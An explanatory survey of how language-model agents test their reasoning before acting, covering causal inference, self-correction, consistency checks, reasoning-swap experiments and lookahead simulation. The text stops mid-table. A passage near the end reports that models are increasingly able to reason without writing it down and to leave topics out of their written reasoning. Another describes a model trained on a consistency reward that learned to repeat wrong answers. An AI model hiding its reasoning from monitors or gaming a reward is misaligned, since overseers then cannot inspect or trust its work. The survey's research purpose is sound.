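# Counterfactual and interventional tests that language-model agents run on their own reasoning before acting

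## How a language-model agent acts, and what it means to test its reasons first

A language-model agent is a large language model that works in a loop with an outside system, such as a mailbox, an online shop or a company database. The model writes an action, software carries it out, the result comes back as text, and the model writes the next action. People give agents tasks with many steps, and an agent makes many assumptions along the way, such as that a file holds what its name suggests or that the "Sam" in the address book is the Sam the user meant. A belief that the next action depends on is a hypothesis, and some of these hypotheses are wrong.

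An agent can test a hypothesis before acting on it by changing the question to see whether its answer holds, imagining the action's outcome, trying the action in a copy of the system, looking for contrary evidence, or running an experiment. Much of the vocabulary for these tests comes from causal inference, the branch of statistics that distinguishes an action's effects from things that merely occur alongside it. These tests matter in practice because a user can ignore a bad answer in a chat window, but can't ignore a payment that an agent has already sent to the wrong person.

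### The loop and its two kinds of action

Heo and colleagues (2026), in *Action Verification Through Conjecture and Refutation for Language Model Agents*, write the agent's loop in symbols. The context before step t is cₜ₋₁ = (u, a₁, o₁, …, aₜ₋₁, oₜ₋₁), where u is the user's instruction, each a is an action, and each o is the resulting observation. The model samples the next action from a probability distribution that depends on this context, aₜ ~ π(· | cₜ₋₁), and the new pair (aₜ, oₜ) then joins the context. In their set-up, an action is a short piece of Python code that calls one or more APIs (interfaces through which one program sends commands to another), and the observation is whatever the code prints, including error messages.

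Jiang, Qian and colleagues (2026) stress in *ACCORD* that an agent at work gets only the environment's replies, with no signal of whether the task is going well. For example, a payment request to the wrong person returns the same success code as a request to the right one.

Write actions change the environment, for example by placing an order, deleting an email or sending money, and many are hard to undo. A read-only check gathers information without changing the environment. Software can often tell the two apart without relying on the model's judgement, because web interfaces label their calls. Jiang and colleagues treat POST, PUT and DELETE calls as writes. Where an environment has no such labels, they have a language model sort its calls once, using their names and descriptions. The distinction is partly a convention. For example, Oh and colleagues let an agent log in to an app during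 a read-only check, even though logging in opens a session.

An example from Oh and colleagues shows how an agent can check its work and still make a mistake. A user asks it to split last night's dinner bill among the attendees. The agent finds the bill and confirms the amount, then opens the event invitation and confirms the guest list. It sends the payment requests but misses a message in which one guest cancelled. If, to use invented figures, the bill is $120 and the invitation names four guests, the agent asks each of them for $30. Only three came, so those three owe $40 each and the fourth owes nothing.

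The agent's hypothesis was that the people on the invitation were the people who attended. Both of its checks were accurate, but neither tested that hypothesis. The invitation reads the same whether or not a guest cancels the next day, and the bill gives a total but no head count. Evidence that is equally likely whether a belief is true or false should not change confidence in the belief. Searching the guests' messages would test the hypothesis, because the search could turn up a falsifier, an observation that would show the hypothesis to be wrong, such as a note saying "can't make it tonight".

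Researchers study mistakes like this one in simulated environments, where a program can inspect the result and nobody loses money. AppWorld simulates nine everyday apps, including email, calendar, file storage and shopping, with 457 APIs and the data of a fictitious user. A task there counts as complete only if the final state passes all its automatic tests. ALFWorld is a set of household tasks in text, with commands such as "take apple 1 from countertop 2". WebShop is an online store in which the agent searches, browses product pages and buys one item to match a request. Crafter is a two-dimensional survival game in which the player gathers materials, makes tools and has to stay fed and out of danger.

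An agent can make a bad write because it lacks a fact or because it overlooks one it already has. Jiang and colleagues examined 30 failed runs each from AppWorld and ALFWorld, all by GPT-5-mini in a plain loop that alternates reasoning and action. On AppWorld, the agent had never gathered the necessary information in 11 runs, and had it in context but overlooked it in 10. On ALFWorld, the figures were 8 and 20. The proportions are rough because the samples are small and a language model labelled the AppWorld runs. Still, both failures are clearly common, and either could explain the dinner bill. The agent may never have opened the messages, or it may have printed a long list of them ten steps earlier, with the cancellation somewhere in the middle.

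### Seeing, doing and imagining

A test is useful only if it answers the right question, and three similar-sounding questions can have very different answers. The observational question is "How do things usually turn out when this action happens?" The interventional question is "How will things turn out if I make this action happen?" The counterfactual question is "How would this case have turned out had the action been different?"

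Statisticians keep them apart with a structural causal model. It consists of a set of variables, a set of background noise terms with known probabilities, and one equation per variable, which computes the variable's value from its direct causes and its noise. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2021), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, give a small one about a drug. In words, its equations come to this:

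- A quarter of people have a natural resistance to a disease. Resistance is one of the noise terms, so nothing in the model explains it.
- Of the resistant people, 95% develop high blood pressure, the symptom Z. Nobody else does.
- Physicians give the drug (X = 1) to 90% of patients with the symptom and to 10% of patients without it.
- With the drug, every resistant patient survives (Y = 1) and every other patient dies. Without it, 70% of resistant patients survive and 30% of the others.

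In this population, 29% of patients take the drug and 21.5% both take it and survive, so P(Y = 1 | X = 1) = 0.215 / 0.29, or about 0.74. Survival among patients who do not take it is 0.32, so the drug looks excellent from observation alone.

The intervention do(X = 1) changes the model by replacing the equation for X with the constant 1 and leaving the rest alone. Pearl (2017), in *A Linear "Microscope" for Interventions and Counterfactuals*, draws the model as a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effect, and the intervention erases every arrow into X. In the drug example, everyone gets the drug regardless of what physicians would have chosen. Only resistant patients then survive, so P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) = 0.25. If nobody gets the drug, survival is 0.7 × 0.25 + 0.3 × 0.75 = 0.40. Giving the drug to everyone therefore lowers survival by 15 percentage points, although the raw comparison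 suggested a gain of 42.

The gap comes from a confounder, a common cause of the action and the outcome. Here the confounder is resistance, which produces the symptom that prompts the prescription and also helps the patient live. Doctors therefore give the drug mostly to people who were going to do well anyway.

Records can sometimes correct for this. Pearl (2013), in *Structural counterfactuals*, gives the formula, which needs a set of recorded variables that blocks the confounding route. Here the symptom is enough:

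P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) = Σ P(Y = 1 | X = 1, Z = z) × P(Z = z), summed over the values of z.

All treated patients with the symptom survive, as do 1.64% of treated patients without it. The symptom occurs in 23.75% of the whole population, so the weighted sum is 1 × 0.2375 + 0.0164 × 0.7625 = 0.25, which is the right answer. If nobody recorded the symptom, collecting more records that omit it would not help.

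A patient did not take the drug and died. Whether she would have lived if she had taken it is a counterfactual question, and Pearl's procedure for answering it has three steps.

1. Infer the noise from what happened (Pearl's word is abduction). Before anything is known about her, the chance that she is resistant is 25%. But most resistant patients get the drug, and most of those who don't get it survive anyway. Untreated deaths make up 48.3% of the population, and resistant people account for only 1.05 points of that. Her chance of being resistant drops to 1.05 / 48.3, about 2%.
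2. Change the variable. Replace the equation for X by X = 1, and keep the updated noise.
3. Recompute. With the drug she survives only if she is resistant, so the answer is about 0.02.

So the same equations give 0.74, 0.25 and 0.02, depending on the question. When the observations fully determine the noise, the third answer is a single value rather than a probability. The University of Lübeck's lecture slides *Counterfactuals* give an example in which a student's exam score is 0.7 × encouragement + 0.4 × homework + noise. Joe has encouragement 0.5, homework 1 and a score of 1.5, so the noise is 0.75. If his homework is changed to 2 and the noise stays at 0.75, his score becomes 1.90.

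In ordinary language, it is easy to miss the difference between learning a fact and changing one. Pearl illustrates it with an old pair of sentences. Most people accept "If Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, someone else did", because they know Kennedy was killed and the sentence only adds a piece of evidence. Few accept "If Oswald hadn't killed Kennedy, someone else would have", which involves imagining that one past event had been different and working out what would have followed. A loosely worded "what if" in a prompt to an agent can be read either way.

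The dinner bill raises all three questions too. Suppose we observe in an agent's logs that payment requests sent straight from the invitation list nearly always went through without complaint. The agent may have skipped the messages mainly for small dinners among close friends, where few people cancel, and read them before splitting larger bills. Party size would then be a confounder, and the logs would make skipping the messages for a party of twelve tonight look safer than it is. If a guest complains, we might also ask whether that evening's requests would have been right had the agent read the messages. This is a counterfactual question, which a success rate cannot settle.

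Bareinboim and colleagues prove that, for almost all structural causal models, observations alone do not determine the effects of interventions, and experiments alone do not determine counterfactuals. Experiments fall short because, as *The Three Layer Causal Hierarchy* explains, nobody can go back and see how patients who took a drug would have fared without it.

Agents are better placed than physicians here because much of what they act on is software, and some software can be rerun. In *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?*, Farzaneh, D'Oro and Simeone (2026) represent a user's prompt, an agent's action, the environment's feedback and the agent's final report in one structural causal model. A language model picks each token (a word or piece of a word) partly at random. If the system keeps the random numbers, the model's noise is known exactly, as in Joe's case, and the system can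 rerun the model on a different prompt with the same numbers. The environment's noise is hidden, so Farzaneh and colleagues train a neural network to infer it from the action and its result, then feed the estimate to a simulator.

One test of this method used an agent that configures a 5G base station. A detailed emulator stood in for the real network and supplied the true counterfactual, because it could run again with the same random seed. Over 100 test cases, the simulator with inferred noise missed the true data rates by 0.15 on average. Running the emulator again with fresh noise missed by 0.28, and the simulator with fresh noise missed by 0.33. The simulator was cruder than the emulator, but it was more accurate than a fresh emulator run when it kept the circumstances of the original case. Running an action again with fresh noise shows how it tends to go, which can differ a good deal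 from how it would have gone in the original case.

### Why rereading is a weak test

The least demanding test is to have the model reread its own reasoning before the action runs. The model has the same training and context on both readings, so it mostly has the same beliefs. If everything in the context makes the invitation look like a reliable list of attendees, it will look reliable on the second reading too. Because rereading adds no new observations, it can catch a mistake in dividing $120 or a cancellation already in the context, but not a cancellation in an inbox the agent never opened.

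Jiang and colleagues adapted Self-Refine, a method in which a model criticises and rewrites its own output, so that GPT-5-mini reviewed each of an agent's write actions before it ran. Task completion on AppWorld fell from 63.7% to 60.1% on the normal tasks and from 42.0% to 40.1% on the harder ones, and success on ALFWorld fell from 70.6% to 62.4%. In the transcripts, they often found that the review introduced new errors, because the reviewer made wrong assumptions about the environment and confidently rejected actions based on them.

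Models may also be worse at correcting their own words than someone else's. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) planted the same mistake either in the user's message or in the model's own earlier text, kept everything else identical, and measured how often the model still reached the right answer. Tsui defines the blind spot as the proportional drop in success rate when the mistake is in the model's text instead of the user's. It averaged 64.5% across 14 open models without special reasoning training, so they recovered from their own errors only about a third as often as from the user's. Adding "Wait" after the error cut the blind spot by 89.3%, which means the models already had the knowledge to correct their errors but weren't using it.

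I would not carry that last figure over to agents, one might say, and Tsui's own data give the reason.

Those errors were planted and of a kind the models could recognise. When the models had made the mistakes themselves, presenting a mistake as the user's led them to correct it in only 4.3% to 10.8% of cases. In the other cases, the models may well have lacked the knowledge they needed. However, *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) describes models, including some without reasoning training, that do recover from errors planted in their chains of reasoning.

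Rereading helps on some tasks. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) gave five models a second pass with no outside feedback and found gains on every benchmark when they pooled the models. The largest gain was on SAT, a puzzle in which the model must find true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula. Solutions to SAT are hard to find but easy to check. The second pass removed about 66% of the errors on average and spoiled a correct answer in at most 2.1% of cases, compared with up to 13.25% on general reasoning and expert-knowledge questions. Within a mixed set of reasoning tasks, gains tended to be larger when answers were easier to check (a rank correlation of 0.65).

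That fits the argument about shared beliefs. On a second reading, a model can check a SAT answer against the formula in the prompt, but it has no list of the people who really came to dinner, so it can only consult its own opinion. Better models may have the same problem, since their remaining errors tend to be harder to correct. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) offers this as a hypothesis, after finding that weaker models corrected their own errors at 1.6 to 1.7 times the rate of a stronger one, though the models it compares are now old.

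### Where else an answer can come from

A stronger test has to use something that the first pass did not. There are five places to look, and for the dinner bill they differ a lot in what the agent could find there.

- The model itself, with a different question. "Is this list right?" invites a yes, while "Who on this list might not have come?" may prompt a search. The model can also write out what it expects the action to do, which is self-simulation. This costs only computing time, but the result is still a prediction.
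- A simulator, or a copy of the environment. The agent could send the payment requests in a copy of the payment app and look at what happens. That would expose a duplicate charge or a rejected account number. It would not expose the cancellation, unless the copy also contained the messages or a simulated guest who objected.
- The live environment, through read-only checks. Here the agent searches the guests' messages and finds the cancellation. The evidence is observed, not predicted, and for this hypothesis it is decisive. Reading has its own limit, which is that it shows the present state of things and not what an action will do to them.
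- Past records. Logs of earlier bills can show how often invitation lists turned out to be wrong, at no risk to anyone, but a comparison between past actions is open to confounding of the kind that made the drug look good.
- A new experiment. Over many dinners, the agent could decide at random whether to read the messages before splitting the bill, and then compare the complaints. Chance would set the choice, so party size could not distort the comparison. The price is that some guests get a wrong request along the way, because the experiment consists of real write actions.

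## Changing the question or the written reasoning to see whether the answer holds

Some tests of an agent's reasoning need only its own model, not the live environment or a simulator. The agent can change a detail of the problem, answer again, and check whether the two answers are consistent. Researchers can also replace the agent's written reasoning to find out whether its actions depend on it at all.

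### Changing a question and changing it back

Nobody knows the right answer to a changed question either. Lin, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Better Think Thrice*, avoid this problem by changing the question twice, so that the second change undoes the first. The answer to the restored question should match the answer to the original, whatever the right answer is. They call this property double counterfactual consistency.

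One example comes from Phi-4, a Microsoft model. A shop sold 40 televisions. A quarter were smart TVs, an eighth were analogue and the rest were OLED.

1. Original question: how many were OLED? The model computes 40 − (10 + 5) = 25.
2. Changed question: suppose a promotion had sold five more smart TVs, with total sales still at 40. The model computes 40 − (15 + 5) = 20.
3. Restored question: suppose the shop cancels the promotion. The model computes 40 − (10 + 5) = 25.

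The original and restored answers agree, so the model passes. It fails on a similar problem about a child's toys. The child has 31 blocks, 8 stuffed animals, 9 rings and an unknown number of bouncy balls, 62 toys in all, so there are 62 − 48 = 14 balls. The model raises the total to 70 and correctly gets 22. When it puts the total back to 62, it also changes the stuffed animals from 8 to 6, and gets 16. Because 16 differs from 14, the test falsely rejects the model's original answer, which was correct.

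A question is a pair (T, Z), where T is the detail that changes and Z is everything else. The model first gives an answer Ŷ(T = 0, Z). It then applies do(T = 1) and answers again, and finally applies do(T = 0) and answers a third time, giving Ŷ′(T = 0, Z). The score is 1 if the first and last answers match and 0 otherwise. Lin and colleagues use this test to check whether a model can intervene on a question and predict what follows from the change. In the toy problem, the model failed to intervene cleanly. The test needs no labeled answers except a few worked examples in the prompt that show the model the format.

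The test checks prediction less strictly than it checks intervention. In the television example, the last calculation starts again from 40 and never uses the 20, so a wrong answer to the changed question would have gone unnoticed. In another example, the model's answer to the changed question is "cannot be determined", and it still passes.

A model's answers vary from one attempt to the next, so the test can also serve as a filter. The model answers all three questions, and if the original and restored answers disagree, the system discards the attempt and tries again. Across all the experiments, the two answers agreed after an average of 3.97 attempts.

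A little algebra shows when such a filter helps. Suppose the model's first answer to some question is right with probability p. A right answer passes the test with probability a, and a wrong one with probability b. Among the answers that pass, the share that are right is

pa / (pa + (1 − p)b).

Suppose 60% of attempts reach the right answer, and the test passes 50% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. The share of right answers then rises from 60% of all attempts to 0.30 / 0.34, or about 88%, of those that pass. If the test passed wrong answers as often as right ones, the share would stay at 60% however many attempts the system discarded.

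Lin and colleagues tried the filter on six open models from the Llama, Phi and Qwen families. On primary-school maths problems with an added condition or irrelevant fact, it substantially improved accuracy compared with asking directly or showing the model worked examples. The Qwen models were an exception on the problems with irrelevant facts because the worked examples in the prompt disrupted their usual reasoning, but they improved too when the prompt gave only instructions. On problems about short Python programs with a hypothetical change to a string, the Llama models improved and the others got worse. On the unaltered maths problems, the filter improved accuracy little or not at all beyond what the worked examples achieved.

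So most of the benefit came on problems altered in a way the models had to reason through. Lin and colleagues suspect that the models have memorised much of the original maths set, which would leave the filter little to correct. In line with that, most models scored higher on accuracy than on consistency on the original maths set, while the opposite held on the unaltered Python problems.

A model can also give consistent answers that are wrong. In one problem, Sydney is 50 and Randolph is five years older, but the instructions are to answer 0 unless Randolph is at least 63 years older than Sydney. A small Llama model calculated that Randolph is 55, wrote that 55 is at least 63, and answered 55. The right answer is 0, but the model passed because it also answered 55 to the restored question. Lin and colleagues had trained this model with consistency as the reward, deliberately continuing past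 their normal stopping point. A model trained this way can learn simply to repeat its first answer.

The test on the dinner bill from the previous section fails in a more ordinary way. The agent splits the $120 bill four ways and gets $30 each, although one of the four people never came. It adds a hypothetical fifth guest and gets $24, then removes that guest and gets $30 again, so it passes the test. The arithmetic reverses whether or not the guest list is right, so a and b are equal and passing is no evidence for the list.

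### Which step of a counterfactual answer fails

A failed consistency test does not show where the reasoning broke down. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Eligibility of LLMs for Counterfactual Reasoning*, split counterfactual reasoning into four tasks. Before each task, they gave the model the correct results of the earlier ones, so that an early mistake could not affect a later score.

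Their running example is a student from a low-income family who had no tutoring, studied five hours a week and scored 78 in an exam. What would the score have been with tutoring? Tutoring is the exposure X, the thing that changes. Family income is a covariate Z, a background factor that stays fixed. Study time is a mediator M, a variable through which the exposure affects the outcome, and the exam score is the outcome Y. The counterfactual score is

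Y′ = f_Y(x′, f_M(x′, z), z),

where x′ is the new value of the exposure. The inner function gives the new study time, nine hours in the example, and the outer one then gives the new score, 85. Using the old five hours in the outer function would miss part of tutoring's effect.

The four tasks are to name these variables, draw the arrows between them, spot which variable the question changes, and infer the new mediator and outcome. Yang and colleagues tested seven models on 11 datasets of text, images, mathematics and code. The models drew the arrows well, mostly scoring above 90 out of 100 on F1, a measure that penalises both wrong items and missing ones. They were also generally good at spotting the change. They had more trouble inferring the new outcome and naming variables, especially the mediator, which the text often leaves unstated. Some of the F1 scores are below.

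| Task | GPT-5, what-if questions in text | GPT-5, code generation | Llama 4 Scout, what-if questions in text | Llama 4 Scout, code generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name the exposure | 92.3 | 71.7 | 88.5 | 66.5 |
| Name the mediator | 87.4 | 66.3 | 81.2 | 64.7 |
| Infer the new mediator | 92.1 | 75.3 | 70.1 | 45.8 |
| Infer the new outcome | 88.0 | 69.4 | 63.5 | 39.2 |

On every dataset, every model scored lower on the new outcome than on the new mediator, even though the models were given the correct variables and graph. They could identify what had changed and which variables depended on which, but they became less accurate as they traced the change along the chain. An agent also has to trace a change this way when it predicts the outcome of an action.

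These are 2025 models, and GPT-5 was already doing well on the text questions, so the size of the problem has probably changed since. Part of the difficulty with mediators may also come from the scoring. In one example, a marathon runner collapses and the expected mediator is dehydration. When prompted to explore several lines of reasoning, the model named overexertion or lack of training. Yang and colleagues treat this as overthinking, but many readers would accept overexertion.

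Attempts to improve GPT-5's performance also suggest that the weak step is reasoning about mediators and outcomes. Prompts that had it reason about these step by step raised its final score on the text questions by 6.2 points. Tools that helped it find the variables stated in the text raised the score by only 1.8 points, and the two together raised it by 9.0.

### Comparing actions by their meaning

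Actions are harder to compare than numbers. The program that Lin and colleagues use compares answers as strings of characters, so it may count "0.5" and "1/2" as a disagreement even though they are equal. With actions, the same string can also mean different things.

*Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (Pona, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) uses a text adventure to show how comparing tokens can mispredict what an agent would have done in a different situation. An agent meets a bear in the woods and can face it (1), hide (2) or run away (3). It picks 2. If it had met a lion in the jungle instead, option 2 would have been to face the lion, and options 1 and 3 would have been the cautious ones. An agent that hid from the bear would presumably be cautious again, but a comparison of tokens treats "2" as the same choice and predicts that it would face the lion.

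The mistake follows from the usual way of keeping a model's randomness fixed between two cases. A language model gives each possible token v a score λ_v. Picking a token at random according to these scores is equivalent to adding a random number U_v to each score and taking the highest total:

token = argmax (λ_v + U_v).

If the agent picked "2", the random number attached to "2" was probably high. Reusing the random numbers in the jungle therefore makes "2" more likely there too, even if it now means something else.

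Pona and colleagues add a variable Y for the meaning of an action in its context, such as cautious or bold. Their method has three steps, illustrated here with invented probabilities.

1. Infer the noise behind the meaning of the observed action. Hiding from the bear was cautious, so this agent probably leans towards caution.
2. Predict the meaning of its action in the new case. Suppose the inferred leaning makes a cautious choice in the jungle 90% likely.
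3. Turn the meaning back into actions. Suppose the model would normally pick options 1, 2 and 3 in the jungle with probabilities 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3. The two cautious options make up 0.6 of the total, so each now gets 0.9 × 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.45, and facing the lion gets the remaining 0.10.

The method needs only samples from the model, not its internal scores. In tests on text games, short biographies and Reddit comments, Pona and colleagues found that it preserved the meaning of the original action more consistently than the token-based method did. A person must still choose the categories or have another language model propose them. Categories that are too coarse hide differences that matter, while overly fine ones make the comparison hard to interpret.

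The same care applies to write actions. The dinner agent might send three payment requests in a single command in one run and send them one at a time in another. The code differs, but the guests receive the same requests. Identical text can also have different effects, since a request to "contact 3" may go to different people depending on the address book.

### Swapping the reasoning between two histories

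Testing an agent's reasoning before it acts assumes that the reasoning influences its actions. An agent could instead choose an action first and then write a plausible justification, in which case correcting the justification would not correct the action.

Mouseli and Moayedi (2026), in *Computation, Not Memory*, tested this in a small simulated file system with three log files and a report. The agent has to archive every unlocked log file without touching a locked one. The opening message gives the lock status of every file. After the agent's second, fourth and sixth commands, a background job flips the lock on a random file. The job announces which file it changed, but not whether that file is now locked. The agent can always work out the current locks from the history by tracking the changes.

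The experiment used two Qwen models that can either reason in writing before each command or answer directly. Without written reasoning, 22.8% of Qwen3-8B's attempts to move or delete a file were on a locked file. With it, the rate was between 1.4% and 2.3%, depending on how much of the model's earlier writing stayed in the prompt. For Qwen3.5-9B, the rate fell from 15.2% to between 3.4% and 4.8%.

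Written reasoning could help just by giving the model more steps of computation, regardless of its content. To test whether the content matters, Mouseli and Moayedi made pairs of histories that were identical except that one log file was locked in one copy and unlocked in the other. Nothing later in the history mentioned that file's lock. After the model wrote its reasoning for each copy, they gave it each history with the reasoning it had written for the other. The table shows the number of pairs in which the model then moved the file.

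| History and reasoning | Qwen3-8B (114 pairs) | Qwen3.5-9B (104 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| File locked, no reasoning | 4 | 9 |
| File unlocked, no reasoning | 18 | 31 |
| File locked, its own reasoning | 0 | 0 |
| File unlocked, its own reasoning | 45 | 41 |
| File locked, reasoning written for the unlocked copy | 43 | 41 |

With their own reasoning, the models never moved the locked file. With the swapped reasoning, they moved it about as often as if it had been unlocked, even though the prompt's history still listed it as locked. When the reasoning stayed the same and only the history changed, the decision changed in at most two pairs. The history therefore affected the decision mainly through the reasoning the model wrote about it, which makes the reasoning a mediator.

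The models differed more when the lock had flipped once since the opening message. Qwen3-8B again followed the swapped reasoning, moving the locked file in 39 of 122 pairs, compared with 4 when it had its own reasoning. Qwen3.5-9B did not follow the swapped reasoning, moving the locked file in 12 of 303 pairs, compared with 7 when it had its own. It rarely moved the unlocked file either, so a swap had little behaviour to redirect.

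Further controls on 400 saved histories per model tested what the reasoning contributes. Without reasoning, 49% of Qwen3-8B's attempts hit a locked file. The rate was 47% when the researchers replaced the reasoning with a row of dots of the same length, and 6% when the model used its own reasoning. An accurate table of every lock, placed just before the command, lowered the rate only to 32%, and the model often moved files that the table listed as locked. In the swap experiment, editing only the statements about locks in the finished reasoning changed the move in just one pair. The action seems to depend more on the plan the reasoning reaches than on the facts it lists. If a check corrects a fact in the agent's context, the agent may therefore need to reason again before its action changes.

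Old reasoning can also go out of date. Mouseli and Moayedi picked 75 moments at which Qwen3-8B had correctly noted that a file was unlocked, then told it that the file was now locked. When the model answered directly, it moved the locked file in 31 cases with its old notes in the prompt and in 10 without them. When it kept the notes but reasoned again, it still moved the file in 21 cases. An agent that has written "guest list confirmed" early in a task could make the same mistake when a guest cancels later.

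The environment is tiny, the two models are small and come from one company, and the swaps give a model text it did not write for that history. But the written reasoning clearly affects the action in these models, so it is worth testing, and one wrong line of planning can lead directly to a bad write.

### Testing a model's explanation of what it did

When a user asks an agent why it did something odd, the agent's explanation may sound convincing but be false. The explanation can be tested, because if a certain detail caused the behaviour, changing that detail should change the behaviour. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) automate this test in *Would this change your answer?*. Their system samples 30 responses to each of many prompts, most of them from real conversations, and a language model picks out unexpected behaviour. An investigating agent then runs 5 to 15 experiments, each of which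 edits the prompt, samples new responses and measures how often the behaviour still occurs.

In one case, Google's Gemma-3-27B had to explain a program containing this function:

randomNum(max, min) = floor(random × max) + min

The random number lies between 0 and 1, so randomNum(10, 2) returns whole numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma gave the wrong range in 26 of 30 responses, typically 2 to 9. When the investigator renamed "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", Gemma made the error in only 1 of 30. The arithmetic had not changed, so the names were misleading the model.

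In another case, closer to an agent's work, a model invented a file name for a tool call when it should have pointed out that the file was missing. The investigation traced this to a formatting instruction to reply with "NO other text", a cause that would have been hard to guess from the invented name alone. Without that instruction, the model flagged the missing file.

Models can also learn to predict such results. Karvonen and colleagues found that training improved models' predictions about their own behaviour, but a different model trained on the same data predicted that behaviour just as well. A model with useful private knowledge of its own workings should have had an advantage, and there was no sign of one.

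Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, reach a more favourable conclusion about explanations. They had 18 models answer questions such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explain their answers. A second model then predicted how the first would answer a similar case, once without seeing the explanation and once with it. They measure the benefit as a share of the possible improvement:

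(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

If explanations raised accuracy from 80% to 85%, for example, the measure would be 0.05 / 0.20, or 25%. The reported values ranged from 11% to 37%. A model's own explanations helped more than other models' explanations of the same answer, even when the other models were stronger. Mayne and colleagues take this as evidence of self-knowledge.

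Karvonen and colleagues trained two models of about eight billion parameters to answer yes or no about specific edits, then tested them for self-knowledge. Mayne and colleagues studied free-form explanations, including those of much larger models. Whether models have private access to their own reasons is still an open question.

Explanations usually help, but between 5% and 15% of those in Mayne and colleagues' tests led every predicting model to the wrong answer. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car continue into four men and swerving into four women. It let the car continue, explaining that it would avoid taking active measures when the numbers were equal. When the sexes were swapped, it swerved into the men. The stated principle required letting the car continue in both cases, so it could have been at most part of the real reason.

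An agent's developer can skip the explanation and rerun the decision with the suspect detail changed. One full investigation by Karvonen and colleagues costs about $1 to $2. That is too much for every click but not for a large payment, and testing a single detail should cost less. In the dinner bill example, removing one name from the invitation would change the amounts the agent plans to request. This would show that the plan depends on the invitation, which gives the agent a hypothesis to test, but it would not reveal the cancellation.

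### When the reasoning is not written down

The swap experiment used models that needed their written reasoning to do the task well. The newest models need it less. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than they expected. One of the institute's tests measures how hard a maths problem a model can solve without writing any working. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong contest student about 40 minutes, while the best earlier model managed problems of about 6 minutes, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (*AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？*, 2026).

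The trend will probably continue. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by researchers at OpenAI, finds that models reason better without written steps when their initial training makes them better at predicting text, and that some changes to their architecture have the same effect. Developers pursue both improvements for other reasons.

A model that can do 40 minutes of contest mathematics without writing out its reasoning should have little trouble keeping track of a few locks. Its written reasoning might then describe a decision it has already made, and swapping the text might change much less than it did for the Qwen models. The institute also found that recent models are better at leaving a specified topic out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggle to do so over tens of thousands of words. Those tests used explicit instructions,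 so they do not show how often models leave things out in normal use.

Changing the prompt still works on such models because it compares only their behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues ran their main experiments with written thinking switched off and could still trace behaviour to a parameter name or a line of instructions. When they applied the method to models that do think in writing, they found many behaviours whose causes were hard to predict even from the written reasoning. The main limitation is that each edit tests only one suspected cause, which the investigator has to think of first.

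## Letting the model imagine the outcome of each action

An agent can also test an action by predicting its outcome. In a design called lookahead, a model writes down the likely outcome of several possible actions, and the agent takes the one whose outcome looks best. Each prediction answers an interventional question without changing the real environment. Usually the same model writes the predictions and chooses between them, which makes this self-simulation. The predictions then come from what the model already knows or believes, so it is not obvious that writing them down should improve the choice.

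### From candidate actions to a choice

The best-known version is WebDreamer, an agent for websites that Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?*, built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Many write actions on the web are hard to undo, so an agent can't simply try each one and go back. WebDreamer repeats four steps:

1. Propose. The model suggests several actions, and a second prompt drops the ones that are beside the point.
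2. Imagine. For each remaining action, the model briefly describes how the page would change.
3. Score. The model rates each imagined outcome 1 if it would complete the task, 0.5 if it is on track and 0 if it is wrong. The system collects several ratings and averages them.
4. Act. The system runs the action with the highest average, reads the real page and starts again.

In one example, the agent could click "Office Products", click "Electronics" or type "Disk" into a search box. It clicked "Electronics", which had an average rating of 0.8. Six ratings of 1 and four of 0.5 would give that average.

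A more general form of the scoring comes from Chen and Chen (2026), in *Self-Simulation as Knowledge Restatement in LLM Agents*. The model reads the task and history h, a candidate action a and a note n about that action, then rates the action from 1 to 9. The score is the average rating, weighted by the probability that the model gives to each digit:

score(a) = Σ r × P(r | h, a, n), summed over r = 1, …, 9.

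The model rates each action together with a note. In lookahead, the note is the action's predicted outcome. If the note is empty, the model rates the action alone. The score is the average of the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the model gives each one, so 60% on a 7 and 40% on an 8 gives a score of 7.4.

On 100 tasks on real websites, WebDreamer succeeded 37.0% of the time, compared with 26.0% for an agent that picked one action at a time. On the simulated sites of VisualWebArena, the rates were 23.6% and 17.6%. An agent that actually tried alternatives on those sites and backtracked did a little better, at 26.2%, but took about 12 to 16 minutes per task, compared with 3 to 4 for WebDreamer.

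Predicting one step ahead worked best. With two or three steps the benefit shrank, because the model kept imagining helpful next actions that the imagined page did not offer. All the paths looked plausible, so the scores no longer distinguished them. The success rates are out of date, but researchers still build on the design. For example, *Self-Improving Agents with World Model Predictive Paths* (2026) borrows a method from control engineering that predicts and weights several candidates.

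Gu and colleagues credited the gain to simulation, because having the model rank the actions without simulated outcomes gave only a small improvement. But removing the simulation also removes text about each action. That text might help by predicting the outcome, by cueing information the model already has, or just by describing the action more fully.

### True, false and imagined outcomes compared

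To separate these explanations, Chen and Chen kept the scoring fixed and changed only the notes. They used ALFWorld, the text-based household game, because a planning program can find the shortest way to finish any of its tasks, which gives every decision a known best action.

The study covered 1,590 decisions from 267 games. Each decision offered four actions, one of which was impossible at that moment, such as taking an object from a shelf the agent had already left. Guessing at random would be right about 26% of the time. The study included three open models, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B. In the main comparison, each model scored notes that it had written itself or that came from the game.

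One placebo note was a neutral sentence cut to the same length as the imagined outcome, and another gave the purpose of the action without predicting anything. Shuffled notes described the outcome of a different candidate action, and flipped notes described every real success as a failure and vice versa. The table shows the percentage of the time each model chose a best action.

| Note beside each action | Llama | Qwen | Gemma |
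|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.7 | 85.3 | 85.3 |
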